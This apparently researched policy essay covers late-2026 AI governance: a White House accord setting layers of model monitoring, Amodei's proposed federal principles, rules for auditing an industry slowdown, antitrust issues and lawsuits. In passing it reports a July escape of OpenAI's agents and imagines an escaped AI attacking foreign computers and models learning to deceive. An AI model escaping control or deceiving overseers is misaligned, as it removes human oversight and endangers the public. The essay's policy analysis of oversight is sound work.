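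On September 29, the leaders of six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, NVIDIA, Meta and xAI) signed a White House agreement called the Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

- Staff monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use.
- A separate internal team checks that the monitoring works.
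- An outside auditor checks it again.
- An independent committee of the board receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

This would be progress at some companies, since Stelling and colleagues scored seven of twelve at zero on internal audit. But the Accord sets no limit on acceptable risk, so a company could have all four layers and still launch a very dangerous model. It also creates no legal duty. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called it "morally binding". His adviser David Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the Accord only "a start".

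### Amodei's five principles

Amodei had asked for mandatory testing in June, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). In November, he proposed five principles for a federal law, which Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, summarises:

- Companies assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and disclose serious incidents.
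- Government agencies or licensed testers examine every frontier model, and the government can block its release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
- Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
- A speed limit, perhaps a waiting period, prevents AI from improving itself without human involvement.
- The law moderates how fast AI abilities advance across the industry.

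The power to block would change the worked comparison the most, because it would apply to a careless rival regardless of its promises. It would also cover internal use, which outsiders rarely see. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process so that officials can't make arbitrary or secret decisions. He hasn't defined an "unacceptable" risk, so the regulator would have the same difficulty as companies that describe their risk tolerance only in words.

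Amodei also wants any federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", as Lotz quotes him, so that states can go further. Federal law overrides SB 53 wherever the two conflict, so a weak federal law could leave the country with less protection than it has now. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei would also keep companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they followed every rule. Mowshowitz agrees on both points but adds that liability isn't enough on its own. That seems right, because a company can't pay for a catastrophe that costs more than the company is worth.

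### What Altman and Brockman propose

Altman and Brockman want AI companies to agree on how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities. The limits would loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a company would have to show that it had enough safeguards. Altman and Brockman write that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future.

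One proposal is to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words. Lower scores are better. An evaluator with access to the model can calculate its perplexity with little computing power. But perplexity mostly reflects what a model learned in pre-training, and later training can change how dangerous the model is. Two systems built from the same base model could start with the same score, and one could later learn to hack or deceive.

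Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it. They suggest only that the limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Amodei's proposals are more useful to a legislator because they at least give someone the authority to refuse permission.

### Contacts with China

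In September, the White House took steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and to encourage further cooperation, which Amodei welcomed. If an AI system escaped and attacked foreign computers, a hotline could help keep the other government from mistaking the attack for a deliberate one, though it wouldn't limit what either country builds.

### Checking that everyone has slowed down

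Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide their internal models, so a joint slowdown needs some way to see what models companies have internally. Amodei considers embedded evaluators the key to this. The evaluators also need a rule they can check compliance with, and the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offers several.

| Rule | Example | What auditors would check | Main weakness |
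|---|---|---|---|
| A minimum share of computing power for customers | 70% | That outside customers really use it | A company could buy useful training data back from a customer |
| A minimum share for published safety research | 25% | That the company publishes the code and results | Researchers may avoid experiments that would reveal valuable methods |
| Only older models may help with AI research | Models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Whether a task counts as AI research | Safety research slows down too, unless the rule exempts it |
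| A maximum level of risk | Less than a 1% existential risk per company per month | Estimates by several outside assessors | Companies will press the assessors for lower estimates |

The rule on published research means auditors don't have to distinguish safety research from research that makes models more capable. They often can't tell the two apart, and a company could disguise one as the other. But if the company has to publish its results, its competitors benefit too, so it has little reason to cheat.

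The project prefers the limit on risk in principle, because it would let a company keep advancing where it had strong evidence of safety. It calls its example of 1% a month enormously high compared with the limits in aviation. Three companies at that limit would together have a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe within a year. The figure comes from an illustration in which regulation lowers the risk of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. It is therefore the lowest risk that seems achievable in the race, and few people would call it acceptable.

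For now, limits on computing power look more practical than limits on existential risk, because an auditor can count hours of chip use, while two competent assessors might disagree about the risk by a factor of ten. The project also suggests a simple temporary pause in which companies use all their computing power to serve customers, leaving none for training.

### Competition law

Agreements between competitors to hold back their products can be illegal, even if their motives are good. American law bars agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and a promise by several companies to delay their next models could look like one. In 1978, the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society had argued that low bids would lead to unsafe work, but the Court didn't accept public safety as a justification for suppressing competition.

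Tanaka (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over AI Slowdown Pact*, reports that four subscribers filed a federal lawsuit in September accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business of illegally agreeing to slow AI progress. They say this hurt people who pay for AI services.

A company can pause on its own, as OpenAI and Anthropic did. It takes more legal risk by privately offering to pause if a rival does the same. Amodei acknowledges that some useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support. The simplest solution is a law requiring every company to wait, because the companies then wouldn't need an agreement. Congress could also exempt specific safety agreements from antitrust law and have a regulator supervise them, so that companies couldn't use the exemption to fix prices.

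### The lawsuit to halt frontier development

On November 12, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco Superior Court under a broad California law against unfair business practices. They are arguing that the companies have not shown enough restraint, and they want a judge to freeze development of the most advanced models. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which the company discovered only days later.

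Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reported on November 13 that no court had ruled on the claims and no defendant had responded. The nonprofits claim that developing superintelligence is itself unlawful. That will be hard to establish because SB 53 lets companies build and launch frontier models as long as they meet its conditions. If the nonprofits won, the order would bind all the defendants, so none would lose ground to another, but developers they haven't sued could continue their work.

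### Developers outside the rules

The most important outsiders are Chinese companies and developers that publish weights. As written, the American laws cover some of them. Both states define deployment to include making a model available for copying or modification, which covers publishing its weights. But California would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no offices or assets in the United States.

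California's SB 53 doesn't cover a company that builds a dangerous model with less than 10^26 operations, and it exempts companies with revenue below $500 million from most of its duties. Legislators accepted these gaps to spare smaller companies, and wrote into the law that models behind the frontier might one day need separate legislation. GLM-5.3 nearly matched Claude Mythos Preview at building exploits, which suggests that they may need it soon. The EU's compute threshold is ten times lower, and its exemptions for open models don't apply to those with systemic risk.

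A slowdown that didn't cover every developer could still be worthwhile. It would give defenders more time to repair software before the strongest models arrived, and developers behind the frontier would have less to copy. But the longer it lasted, the more of the danger would come from the developers it didn't cover.

### The case against binding rules

Opponents of binding rules worry most about China. A year-long American pause could use up the United States' whole lead over China. The most powerful AI might then belong to an authoritarian state, which could use it against other countries or its own people. A law might also stop a launch that would have made the world safer.

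This could happen in a version of the worked comparison with two rivals, one American and one Chinese, each as dangerous as the original rival. Suppose a law makes the company wait and cuts the danger of the American rival's launch from 20% to 4%, but doesn't affect the Chinese rival. The total risk is then 12.7%. If the company could launch early and this halved each rival's chance of launching, the total would be 10.7%, so the law would increase the risk by making the company wait. If an early launch deterred only the American rival, the total would be 15.4%, so making the company wait would reduce the risk.

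The second case is more realistic. Z.AI and Moonshot AI both published models comparable to Anthropic's after Anthropic launched its own. But the calculation leaves out the military and political value of a lead, which is a serious reason not to give it up.

Amodei's answer is to slow down at home while keeping advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and remote access to data centres from China. He would also improve security against theft and crack down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The AI Futures Project adds that an American slowdown would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and fewer advances to steal. This is plausible, but nobody knows how much of China's progress depends on American models. The argument about China is therefore a strong objection to a long pause by the United States alone,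 but a weak one to mandatory tests that take a few weeks.

The second objection is that delay means lost benefits. Trump has promised not to "stifle" a technology he expects to eclipse the Industrial Revolution. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, also takes this objection seriously. But people could keep using existing models during a slowdown, and the 70% rule would require companies to devote most of their computing power to serving those models. The loss would be whatever newer models could have added in the meantime, which could mean many lives if AI is about to cure major diseases.

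Opponents also argue that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. Anthropic can pay for lawyers, testers and secure offices for evaluators much more easily than a new competitor can, and Amodei says that critics have accused the company of seeking rules for its own benefit. The $500 million threshold partly addresses this by exempting small companies. A limit on the most capable models would help smaller competitors catch up, but a licence that every developer needed would hold them back, especially if the leading companies helped write the conditions.

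Officials could also misuse a power to block launches. The AI Futures Project warns that a government could use subjective risk assessments to punish a company it disliked. The worry is plausible, given that Basu describes Amodei as a "bogeyman" to Trump's supporters. Limits on computing power that apply equally to every company are harder to abuse, and a right of appeal to a court would help address any remaining abuse.

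Binding federal rules may not come soon, even though Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January and have promised to make AI a priority. Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan told Stanton that some Republicans might now work with them. But Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house.
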